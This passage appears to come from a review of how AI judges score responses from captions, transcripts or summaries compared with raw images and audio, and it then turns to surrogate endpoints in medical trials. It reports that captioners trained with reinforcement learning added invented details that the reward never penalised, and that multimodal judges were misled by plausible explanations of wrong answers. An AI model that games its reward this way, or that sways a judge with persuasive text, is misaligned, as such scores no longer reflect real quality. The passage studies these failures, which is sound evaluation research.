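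A compromise is to list the kinds of detail to include without revealing the question. *CaptionQA* tried this with prompts that listed categories such as colour, position and text. Compared with a plain request for a very long caption, scores fell in 23 of 25 categories, by an average of 10.8 points. The captions were longer, but the models tended to fill in the list with short, formulaic phrases. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.0% to 72.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score fell only from 81.0% to 80.2%. A better-designed list might work, but adding a list by default is risky.

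A describer can also learn what people usually ask. In *CAPWAP*, Fisch, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a captioning model on images paired with questions and answers. The model wrote a caption without seeing the question, and a separate text model tried to find the answer in the caption. The closer its answer was to the correct one, the higher the captioning model's reward in reinforcement learning.

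One dataset came from VizWiz, an app that visually impaired people use to ask about photographs they have taken. Ordinary captioning models wrote things like "a plate of food" when the user wanted to know which frozen dinner it was. With captions from the best of these models, the text model gave the exact answer to 6.0% of the questions, compared with 22.5% after the new training. On another dataset, it gave the exact answer to 24.2% of the questions with captions from the trained model, compared with 16.5% with general captions written by people. These percentages are low partly because the captions were short and had to contain the answer word for word.

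The gains depended on training with the right kind of question. A describer trained on one of the other datasets did little better on VizWiz questions than an ordinary captioning model.

The trained captions also lost accuracy. The reward did not penalise false statements as long as the caption contained the answer. Human raters judged the trained captions at least as faithful to the image as ordinary ones in 72% of comparisons on VizWiz, but in only 33% on the general question set. This can make the captions less useful to a judge that works from descriptions, because invented details do more harm than missing ones.

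### Summaries of long texts

With long texts, the judge often receives a summary of the response itself. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, tested this on novels averaging 121,000 tokens. They collected 600 recent books with reader ratings from the review site Goodreads and used 150 as a test set. For the summary method, a model read each book chapter by chapter, updating a plot summary and a character analysis. The judge received these along with the book's details and a few excerpts to show the writing style.

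They compared this with three other methods. The first gave the judge each chapter with a summary of the earlier ones, then averaged the chapter scores. The second revised a single evaluation after every chapter. The third gave the judge the whole book at once, if the book fit within the judge's limit. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the judge's overall scores and the reader ratings.

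| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of chapter scores | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| Summary | 0.134 | 0.144 |
| Evaluation revised after each chapter | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Whole book at once | 0.055 | 0.048 |

All of these correlations are weak. Ignoring ties, 0.134 means the judge put two books in the same order as readers about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 150 books, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.05, so the small lead of chapter scores over summaries may not be real. The summary method is also much cheaper for repeated evaluations. Replacing GPT-4o's summaries with ones from the far cheaper GPT-4o-mini caused no significant loss.

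The summaries were probably not the main limitation. Yang and Jin also trained a small model, NovelCritique, on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books. Given the same kind of summary, it reached a correlation of 0.277, which means it put about 64% of pairs in the right order. Some of that improvement may come from learning which genres and premises readers like, since the model was also given that information. But general models missed something that predicts readers' opinions, even when they were given the whole book.

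Summaries seemed to lose information about style. When GPT-4o scored only the quality of the writing, its scores had a correlation of 0.102 with readers' overall ratings when it read the novels chapter by chapter, and 0.045 when it read summaries with excerpts. For DeepSeek-v2.5, the correlation fell from 0.070 to 0.018. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but a few sample paragraphs are obviously a weak basis for judging the prose of an entire novel.

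## Does a judge that sees the raw input do better?

In most studies that tested both kinds of judge, those that saw the image did about as well as those that worked from text, and in several the text judges did better. A judge that sees the image can't be misled by a bad caption, but it can still grade badly with all the evidence available, which partly explains these results.

### Screenshots and descriptions of screenshots

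Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on deciding whether AI agents that operate websites and phones had completed the user's task. GPT-4V looked at screenshots, while two text models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, read descriptions of them. Qwen-VL-chat, a small open model, wrote the descriptions. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions by GPT-4V, after correcting obvious errors in those descriptions by hand. All the judges also received the user's instruction and a list of the agent's actions. Most of the tests used only the final screenshot, because adding earlier ones had not helped in preliminary trials.

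For the web tasks, the correct verdicts came from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks. Each task has a handwritten test that checks the outcome, for example by looking up the status of an element on the page. For the phone tasks, people judged whether each run had succeeded. The runs came from three AI agents and a set of human demonstrations on 120 Android tasks. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the correct one.

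| Judge | What it received | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | Screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 | Description | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral | Description | 74.4% | 92.9% |

The best description judge beat GPT-4V on both benchmarks, but by only about a dozen runs on each and with a different text model each time, so the comparison is best read as a tie. Mixtral was almost 8 points behind GPT-4 on WebArena and 3 points ahead of it on Android, so the choice of text model mattered at least as much as whether the judge saw the screen.

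On WebArena, every judge in the table was also less accurate than one that always answered "failed", which would have been right about 85% of the time because the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks. On Android, GPT-4V and both description judges ranked the four sets of runs in the same order as people did, but this was an easy test because one agent almost never succeeded and the human demonstrations succeeded far more often than the rest.

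The results for Qwen-VL-chat are more informative, because a version of this model looked at the screen in both setups. When it also gave the verdict, its verdicts were correct about 70% of the time. When it only described the screen and Mixtral gave the verdict, accuracy rose by 6 points on WebArena and by 23 on Android. Mixtral's better reasoning can't explain the whole gain, because the describer also had extra training on screenshots and received the output of a text-recognition program. Still, a weak model that sees the screen can be a worse judge than a text model that works from the weak model's description.

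Pan and colleagues examined 30 mistaken WebArena verdicts from each judge and attributed each one to the first step that failed. The caption had lost critical information in about 10% of the description judges' errors, or roughly three cases per judge. GPT-4V had misread the screenshot in about 5% of its errors. Faulty reasoning accounted for about 50% of the errors by GPT-4 and GPT-4V and 70% of Mixtral's, and most of the others came from ambiguous tasks. The samples are small. But captioning comes before reasoning, so few of the errors attributed to reasoning can also have involved a lost detail, and even perfect captions would have prevented few of the errors examined.

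They also used the verdicts to tell a web agent when to try again. GPT-4V's verdicts raised the agent's success rate by a relative 29%, and Mixtral's by 16%. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the captions either, since Mixtral was the less accurate judge on WebArena. In this setup, wrongly judging a task "failed" did more harm than wrongly judging it "succeeded", because an agent that repeated a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time.

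All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones are better at both reading screens and reasoning, so the two kinds of judge may compare differently now.

### The same judge with captions and with images

GPT-4V and the text-only judges differed in more than their input, so a better test would keep the same judge and only replace the captions with images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, as a check on their main experiment. They study "mirages", in which a model treats a blank or unrelated image as if it showed what the question is about. For example, when given a black image and asked where the colon was most prominent, one model answered that it was in the upper right quadrant. The researchers trained models to decline such questions and had GPT-5.5 count the remaining mirages.

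GPT-5.5 normally judged from a caption of at most twelve words that named the type of image and its main subject. For the check, it judged 12,000 responses a second time with the images attached and everything else unchanged. The responses came from four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each version had answered 1,000 questions three times: with a blank image, with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and with a wrong image of a different kind.

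GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict both times on 97.9% of the responses. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With either input, GPT-5.5 called about 32% of the responses mirages. Two unrelated judges with that rate would agree about 57% of the time, so κ is (0.979 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566), or 0.95. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

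In 162 of the remaining 255 disagreements, GPT-5.5 flagged the response as a mirage only when it had captions. In the other 93, it did so only when it had images. If the captions had only added random noise, the split should have been close to even, and one this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance.

High agreement doesn't rule out a consistent bias, because agreement depends on the number of disagreements and hardly at all on their direction. With 97.9% agreement, the 255 disagreements could cancel out, or they could all go the same way and move the mirage rate by 2.1 percentage points. Here the net difference was 69 responses, which moved the rate by 0.6 points.

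The direction depended on the type of image.

| Image the model received | Same verdict | Flagged only with captions | Flagged only with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 99.8% | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong, different kind | 98.3% | 45 | 22 |
| Wrong, same kind | 95.5% | 113 | 66 |

The disagreements were balanced when the image was blank and the caption had nothing to leave out. They leaned one way only when the caption could omit something. The grading rules may explain this. A response that correctly describes the wrong image does not count as a mirage, but a twelve-word caption often lacks the details that the response mentions, so GPT-5.5 probably mistook accurate remarks for inventions.

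In this test the tilt was too small to change the ranking. It raised the four versions' mirage rates by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, so it could reverse the order of two models only if their rates were within about half a point of each other. The actual rates ranged from about 5% to 57%. The tilt matters more for individual responses from a good model. In the version with the fewest mirages, about 174 responses were judged to be mirages from the captions, but 13 of those were not judged to be mirages when GPT-5.5 saw the image.

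The conditions also favoured the captions. The prompt stated whether the image was blank or unrelated, so GPT-5.5 had the most important fact before it read the caption. Agreement would probably be much lower if the verdict depended on a small visual detail, such as the colour of a cup.

### Agreement with people

Comparing verdicts based on captions with verdicts based on images shows whether the input changes the verdict, but not which verdict is right. In a separate check, two people labelled 420 responses and a third settled their disagreements. Ahmed and colleagues compared these labels with the caption-based verdicts and found a kappa of 0.628. GPT-5.5 called 39.0% of the responses mirages, while the human labellers called 24.6% mirages.

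Giving GPT-5.5 the images would do little to close that 14-point gap, because images had changed its mirage rate by less than a point. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since GPT-5.5's rules allowed garbled responses to count as mirages, while people gave them a separate label. When the researchers treated mirages and garbled responses the same way, kappa rose to 0.837.

People and GPT-5.5 also ranked two versions of the model in opposite orders. People put the mirage rate at 39.4% for the original model and 22.4% for a version trained with the method's two stages in reverse order. Working from captions, GPT-5.5 put the rates at 44.8% and 51.4%. Given the images, it still put the trained version at 51.1%, so seeing them barely helped. Garbled responses may explain some of this too. According to the paper's main text, the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions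 tested, but its appendix gives a different order for three of them.

### Recordings and transcripts

In speech, some judges that hear the recording do much worse than text judges. Human listeners in *MTalk-Bench* heard the original audio, made about 1,600 pairwise comparisons of responses, and gave another 1,600 or so ratings of single responses against 7 to 9 yes-or-no criteria. The audio judges' correlations with the listeners were near zero, and one of these judges, GPT-4o Realtime, reversed the order of two models that listeners found easy to separate. On the tone criteria, listeners gave Qwen-Omni-Turbo 78.8 points out of 100 and Kimi-Audio 50.1, while GPT-4o Realtime, judging the same kind of responses from audio, gave them 66.3 and 75.6.

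The notes that helped the text judges were probably also more accurate than a describer's would be. Annotators had written the emotions and background sounds into the dialogues before anyone recorded them, so the notes on the user's speech probably came from the script. A describer working from the recording would have missed or mislabelled some of those emotions and sounds.

A fairer comparison uses the same model to judge from the audio and from a plain transcript. Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Hearing Between the Lines*, using two existing collections of spoken responses that people had compared in pairs. On 497 pairs from SpeakBench, Gemini matched the human label 59.8% of the time from transcripts and 51.4% from audio. On 314 pairs from S2S-Arena, the figures were 78.8% and 78.6%.

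SpeakBench includes requests for things like a particular accent or speaking style, which a transcript cannot show. Chandra and colleagues therefore conclude that the original labels give too much weight to the words and too little to how they sound, and call the labels "hackable". They also object that S2S-Arena forced raters to pick a winner even when both responses were bad, and that a tie on SpeakBench could mean either that both were good or that both were bad.

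They had the pairs labelled again. An annotator first compared the two responses on content, voice quality and delivery (tone, emotion and speaking style), and then overall. Each comparison had four options (the first response wins, the second wins, "both good" or "both bad"), so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows how often each judge matched the new labels. The last column is TRACE, their own method, which gives the text model a transcript and automatic measurements of pitch, loudness, speed, emotion, accent and sound quality.

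| New labels | Audio | Transcript | Transcript and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, overall | 61.1% | 62.7% | 68.6% |
| S2S-Arena, overall | 47.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| SpeakBench, delivery | 21.4% | 29.8% | 39.6% |
| S2S-Arena, delivery | 37.7% | 35.4% | 48.1% |

The audio judge did no better than the transcript judge on the new labels either, even on delivery, which a transcript barely captures. So although the old labels may well have favoured the words, Gemini also failed to make good use of the audio.

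TRACE's advantage also needs qualifying. The annotator rated both responses bad in 181 of the 314 pairs from S2S-Arena, so always answering "both bad" would have been right 57.6% of the time, slightly more often than TRACE. In the 113 pairs where the annotator preferred one response, the audio judge picked that response 86.7% of the time, the transcript judge 84.1% and TRACE 73.5%. The audio judge's lead over the transcript judge is only about three pairs. TRACE probably did worse because it was quicker to rate both responses bad, which helps with spotting failures but not with ranking responses.

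TRACE also cost less than judging from audio. With GPT-4o as the judge, scoring SpeakBench cost $4.16 with TRACE, $12.53 from audio and $2.76 from transcripts alone.

The new labels are imperfect. One student annotated each collection, and when the researchers had a sample rated again, only 60% of the overall verdicts matched on SpeakBench and 75% on S2S-Arena. A judge that reaches 68.6% on SpeakBench may be close to the limit of what these labels can measure.

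### How well audio judges hear

A more direct test is to ask an audio model simple questions about sound. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SpeakBench, gave GPT-4o-Audio pairs of clips and asked whether two pronunciations of a word matched, or which clip was faster. The correct answers came from human annotators for pronunciation and from a calculation of speech sounds per second for speed. With a basic prompt, the model was right 46.0% of the time on pronunciation and 46.9% on speed, slightly worse than guessing. People scored 69.5% and 77.8%.

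Part of the problem was how the model received the clips. When the researchers joined the two clips into a single recording, accuracy on pronunciation rose to 66.0%, close to the human score. Speed remained difficult to judge, and the best setup they tried reached 63.7%. In about half of the speed comparisons with the basic prompt, the model chose whichever clip came second as the faster one in both orders, so its answer cannot have depended on the speed.

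Yet audio judges ranked whole systems well. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered the 13 speech systems in SpeakBench much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This rose to 0.91 when it judged words, delivery and sound quality in separate prompts and the majority verdict decided. The correlations in *MTalk-Bench* were probably near zero because people were rating something different. Those results concern tone and background sound specifically, while the SpeakBench labels reflect overall preference, which a judge can often predict from the words. Audits that keep the words and change only the voice can separate the ability to predict preference from the ability to judge sound.

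### Seeing the image but trusting the response

With images, too, judges make errors that better perception would not fix. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses about images and made copies that changed visual details, such as a colour, a number or a position, but left the reasoning intact. The judge saw the image and had to score the original above the altered copy. The researchers knew which response contained the false detail because they had constructed the pairs.

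They also asked each judge directly about the image. This let them separate errors where the judge misperceived the image from errors where it answered the direct question correctly but still did not prefer the right response.

| Judge | Wrong on the pair and the direct question | Wrong on the pair only | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

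More than half of the errors were of the second type. A direct question points the judge to the relevant detail, whereas a judge reading a fluent response has to notice an error without being prompted. Consistent with this, both judges did much better when the altered response also contained bad reasoning, because they could reject it without checking the image.

Training can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B to rank correct responses first, responses with a visual error second, and responses with both visual and reasoning errors last. Its error rate fell to 14.3%, but in about half of the remaining errors it still answered the direct question correctly. Both of the original judges are small, and stronger models may be less prone to the problem.

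But larger models have a related weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 180 answers by GPT-5.4 mini to questions about medical images, charts and scenes that tend to provoke hallucination. Of these, 96 were wrong according to the source datasets' answer keys.

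The judges did poorly even without explanations. On average they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the correct ones. The wrong answers were real mistakes by a capable model, so they were harder to catch than random errors, but every judge could see the image that contradicted them.

Adding an ordinary explanation of the answer made the judges more lenient, and they rejected only 29.7% of the wrong answers. They rejected 28.6% when shown the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with its answer, and 29.9% when shown arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques, so those techniques added nothing. Judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when generic filler was added instead.

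The judges also became more willing to accept correct answers. To separate leniency from ability, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and k the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

ability = z(w) − z(k), and strictness = ½[z(w) + z(k)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A judge that rejects more of everything becomes stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong. Explanations lowered average strictness by about 0.4 and left average ability almost unchanged. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

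If every response comes with an explanation and the judge is equally lenient towards all of them, their ranking may not change. The ranking can be wrong when the judge compares a wrong answer that has an explanation with a correct one that has none, or a verbose model with a terse one. The effect averaged about 20 points for the open models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when explanations were present. Warning the judge, or having it solve the question first, helped only some models.

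The study did not include description judges, so it can't show whether they are easier or harder to mislead. But these judges read the same explanations and have less evidence that could contradict them.

The mirage experiments suggest that a judge might reach a confident verdict without an image, so supplying one doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten widely used vision-language models before any extra training. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of the responses to blank or wrong images treated the image as if it supported the question. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but developers build raw-input judges from models of the same type.

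### Why a raw-input judge is not the truth

The LLaVA-Hound study tested a description judge by measuring how often it agreed with GPT-4V, which saw the input. This kind of test can make a description judge look better or worse than it is, because the judge that sees the input can also be wrong. On the altered responses, for example, Flex-Judge-VL-7B was wrong about 23.5% of the pairs. A description judge that got every pair right would agree with it on only 76.5% of them, and would seem to be wrong about the rest.

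Shared faults have the opposite effect. GPT-5.5 with captions agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5.5 with images (kappa 0.95), but less with people (0.63). Treating the image-based verdicts as the truth would have made the caption-based ones look nearly flawless.

Some tasks have better standards. WebArena's tests check the outcome of a task, a program can calculate speaking rate, and researchers who plant an error know which response contains it. For most open-ended responses, the only option is for people to judge carefully from the raw input, and the 60% agreement on SpeakBench shows that even careful human judgement needs more than one rater.

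## How does medicine decide whether a substitute measurement can be trusted?

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

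The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats subsided entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died within about ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The threefold rise in deaths that later accounts often report fits only the combined count of deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which was 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

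Every patient in the comparison had responded well on the surrogate, so a failure to suppress the extra beats can't explain the result. The investigators later counted deaths by cause and also found more deaths from heart problems other than arrhythmia among patients on the drugs (17 against 5), but they could not identify the mechanism.

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets used CAST as a leading example in a 1996 article on surrogate endpoints and warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Extra heartbeats may predict death because both result from a damaged heart, and suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. A drug can also affect survival in ways that a recording of the heartbeat doesn't show.

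A surrogate can also hide a benefit. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, cites a trial of gamma interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The drug had no visible effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria, but it cut the rate of recurrent serious infections to about a third.

### Prentice's criteria

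The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint in 1989. Let Z be the treatment (0 for placebo, 1 for the drug), S the surrogate and T the true outcome. S is a valid surrogate if a test for a treatment effect on S is also a valid test for an effect on T, which means that the treatment leaves S unchanged exactly when it leaves T unchanged.

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out four conditions for checking this, where f is a probability distribution.

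| Condition | Formula | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the outcome | f(T\|Z) ≠ f(T) | There is an effect to predict |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | f(S\|Z) ≠ f(S) | The surrogate responds to the treatment |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | f(T\|S) ≠ f(T) | The surrogate carries information about the outcome |
| Given the surrogate, treatment adds nothing | f(T\|S,Z) = f(T\|S) | The surrogate captures the whole treatment effect |

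The fourth condition is the demanding one. The probability of an outcome under a treatment is always

P(T|Z) = Σₛ P(T|S=s, Z) · P(S=s|Z).

If the fourth condition holds, Z drops out of the first factor, and the treatment can change T only by changing how many patients have each value of S. A treatment that doesn't affect S then can't affect T either.

Buyse and Molenberghs applied the conditions to a trial of interferon-alpha for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true outcome was losing at least three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful. At six months, 54% of the 87 patients on interferon had lost at least two lines, compared with 37% of the 103 on placebo. At one year, 54% of the interferon group and 38% of the placebo group had lost at least three.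 The surrogate also strongly predicted the true outcome. Of the patients who had lost at least two lines at six months, 80% had lost at least three at one year, compared with 17% of the others.

To check the fourth condition, they compared patients with the same result at six months. Among those who had lost two lines, 81% on interferon and 79% on placebo went on to lose three. Among the others, the figures were 22.5% and 13.8%. Neither difference is statistically significant, which is consistent with the condition but doesn't prove it, because the condition requires a difference of zero. The second pair of figures rests on nine patients in each group, and a trial this small could easily miss a real effect that bypasses the surrogate.

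A surrogate with more than two values can mislead even when its relationships with the treatment and the outcome are all exactly right. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with 500 patients per group. The chance of the outcome is 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on whether the surrogate is low, medium or high, and the treatment makes no further difference. The treatment moves 200 patients out of the medium category, half to low and half to high. This changes the surrogate, but 280 patients have the outcome in each group.

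The definition itself is even stricter for continuous measurements. In *Prentice’s Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004) proved that if S and T follow normal distributions, the definition holds only when they correlate perfectly among patients on the same treatment. They also quote a later comment in which Prentice wrote that he had wanted to show how rarely an early surrogate gives direct information about a later outcome, and had not meant to encourage the use of his framework in any particular setting.

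### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

Laurence Freedman and colleagues replaced the fourth condition with a matter of degree in 1992. Let β be the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β.

If adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole effect, PE is 1. Freedman proposed accepting a surrogate when the lower confidence limit of PE exceeded a chosen level, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

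PE is not a true proportion, because it can be negative or exceed 1. It exceeds 1 when the adjusted effect has the opposite sign from the original one. Because β is in the denominator, the estimate becomes very unstable when the treatment effect is small or uncertain. In a study of advanced colorectal cancer that Molenberghs cites, PE was 0.51 with a 95% confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99. Meeting Freedman's threshold requires an exceptionally clear treatment effect, which few trials find.

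PE also mixes separate quantities. For continuous measurements,

PE = λ · ρ · α/β,

where α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, ρ is the correlation between S and T among patients on the same treatment, and λ is the ratio of their standard deviations. Two surrogates can therefore have the same PE for quite different reasons. Buyse and Molenberghs proposed reporting ρ separately, together with the relative effect β/α, which converts an effect on the surrogate into an effect on the outcome.

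A single trial can estimate ρ well because it has many patients, but it provides only one pair of treatment effects. Using the relative effect to predict the result of another trial means drawing a line from zero through one point and assuming that the next trial will fall on it.

### Evidence from many trials

Marc Buyse and colleagues addressed this in 2000 by combining trials. For patient j in trial i, their model is

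Sᵢⱼ = μ_Sᵢ + αᵢZᵢⱼ + ε_Sᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = μ_Tᵢ + βᵢZᵢⱼ + ε_Tᵢⱼ.

Each trial has its own averages on placebo (the μ terms) and its own treatment effects, αᵢ on the surrogate and βᵢ on the outcome. The ε terms are the remaining differences between individual patients.

The model yields two measures of a surrogate, both between 0 and 1. The individual-level measure, R²_indiv, is the squared correlation between ε_S and ε_T. If it is high, patients who do better than expected on the surrogate also tend to do better than expected on the outcome. The trial-level measure, R²_trial, is the share of the variation in βᵢ that αᵢ and μ_Sᵢ predict. If it is high, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also tend to have larger effects on the outcome.

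A doctor predicting how a particular patient will fare needs the first measure, while a regulator deciding whether a drug works needs the second. Alonso and colleagues stress that neither implies the other. Tumour shrinkage could be a poor guide to how long each patient lives and still predict which drugs extend life on average, because individual variation averages out over a large trial. It could also predict how long each patient lives but not which drugs extend life, if healthier patients have more shrinkage and live longer but the drugs affect only one of the two.

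Molenberghs reports both measures for three diseases, two of which are cancers. For the cancers, the surrogate is the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies, and the outcome is overall survival.

| Disease | PE (95% interval) | R²_trial (95% interval) | R²_indiv (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 0.61 (−0.19 to 1.41) | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.86) | 0.48 (0.38 to 0.59) |
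| Advanced ovarian cancer | 1.34 (0.73 to 1.95) | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.90) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | 0.51 (−4.97 to 5.99) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.72) | 0.57 (0.52 to 0.62) |

The R² measures are much more stable than PE, and their values differ clearly between ovarian and colorectal cancer. They still depend on how researchers define the endpoints and the trials. For macular degeneration, R²_trial fell to 0.38 when Alonso and colleagues used the yes-or-no thresholds instead of the number of letters patients could read. Those data also came from one trial, so the analysis treated each treatment centre as a separate trial. Some centres had only two patients, so their estimated treatment effects are little more than noise.

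A high R²_trial doesn't show how large an effect on the surrogate must be to predict a benefit. To measure this, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse introduced the surrogate threshold effect in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome.

The threshold depends on how uncertain the prediction is. Part of the uncertainty comes from estimating the relationship in past trials, and part from measuring the surrogate in the new one. Larger samples reduce both. What remains, even with unlimited data, is a variance of

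(1 − R²_trial) · Var(b),

where Var(b) is the variance of the treatment effect on the outcome between trials. Suppose those effects have a standard deviation of one month of survival. With an R²_trial of 0.75, the prediction error has a standard deviation of half a month, so the predicted benefit must be about one month before its 95% interval excludes zero. The surrogate threshold effect is whatever improvement in the surrogate predicts that month. With an R²_trial of 0.94, a predicted benefit of about half a month would be enough.

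### Comparing the same patients

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin raised a different objection to Prentice's approach in 2002. Checking the fourth condition means comparing treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value. But the treatment has already influenced that value, so the two groups may contain different kinds of patient. For example, people whose heartbeat is irregular despite an effective drug may be much sicker than those with an irregular heartbeat on placebo.

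Their alternative starts from what would happen to each patient under either treatment. S(0) and S(1) are the patient's surrogate values on placebo and on the drug, and T(0) and T(1) are the corresponding outcomes. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, S is a principal surrogate if

P(T(1) | S(0)=S(1)=s) = P(T(0) | S(0)=S(1)=s) for every s.

Among patients whose surrogate the treatment would not change, the treatment must not change the distribution of outcomes either. Frangakis and Rubin called this property causal necessity. The comparison is between the same group of people under both treatments, so differences between patients can't distort it.

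Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1), and researchers need further assumptions to identify the group. A later extension covers patients whose surrogate does change. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (Roberts, Elliott and Taylor, 2022) uses a curve that plots the average effect on the outcome against the effect on the surrogate, E[T(1) − T(0) | S(1) − S(0) = s]. For a good surrogate, the curve passes through zero when s is zero and moves away from zero elsewhere.

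Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim argued that people want a surrogate for prediction, and that principal surrogacy fails to capture this. They gave a counterexample in which a surrogate reliably predicts treatment effects but fails the criterion, and another in which a surrogate passes but is useless for prediction.

For example, suppose a blood test is too coarse to register small improvements. Its average change could still track the average benefit closely from trial to trial, but some patients would benefit without any change in the test, so it would not be a principal surrogate. Conversely, if a drug changes the surrogate in every patient, no patient has S(0) equal to S(1), so the criterion holds whatever the drug does to survival.

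### The surrogate paradox

Steffen Lauritzen proposed a stronger requirement in 2004. S is a strong surrogate if the treatment affects the outcome only by changing S. Every strong surrogate is also a principal surrogate. If a drug improves S, and improving S helps patients, it seems natural that the drug must help patients too.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that a treatment can make the outcome worse on average even when the treatment improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average. They named this the surrogate paradox.

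Their example, reproduced in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016), concerns an imaginary drug for irregular heartbeats. In it, 30% of patients are vulnerable and 70% are resilient, but doctors can't tell them apart. A vulnerable patient survives with probability 0.98 if the heartbeat is steady and always dies if it is not. A resilient patient survives with probability 0.99 if the heartbeat is steady and 0.98 if it is not. The drug affects survival only through the heartbeat, so the heartbeat is a strong surrogate for survival.

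On placebo, the heartbeat is steady in 98% of vulnerable patients and 2% of resilient ones. On the drug, it is steady in 79% of vulnerable patients and 99% of resilient ones. With 1,000 patients in each group, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Vulnerable (300) | Resilient (700) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady heartbeat on placebo | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Steady heartbeat on the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
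| Alive on placebo | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Alive on the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

The drug raises the share of patients with a steady heartbeat by 62 percentage points. Survival would be 30 points higher if every patient had a steady heartbeat than if none did. Yet 49 more patients per 1,000 die on the drug than on placebo. The drug steadies the heartbeat of nearly all the resilient patients, who hardly need it, but disturbs it in 57 vulnerable patients, who die as a result.

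The example's death rates of 2.6% and 7.5% are close to CAST's, but the example probably doesn't explain the deaths in CAST, because the trial admitted only patients whose extra beats had already subsided on the drug.

Without the hidden difference between patients, the drug's effect on survival would equal the product of the other two effects, 0.622 × 0.301, or a gain of about 19 percentage points. That gain is impossible here because fewer than 3% of the patients on placebo die. A randomised trial doesn't remove the problem. It makes the two treatment groups alike, but it doesn't assign the heartbeat at random, so vulnerability can still affect both heartbeat and survival.

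### Which criteria exclude it?

Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox is compatible with Prentice's criteria, principal surrogacy and strong surrogacy. For Prentice's criteria, this needs some qualification. If the fourth condition holds exactly and the surrogate has only two values, then

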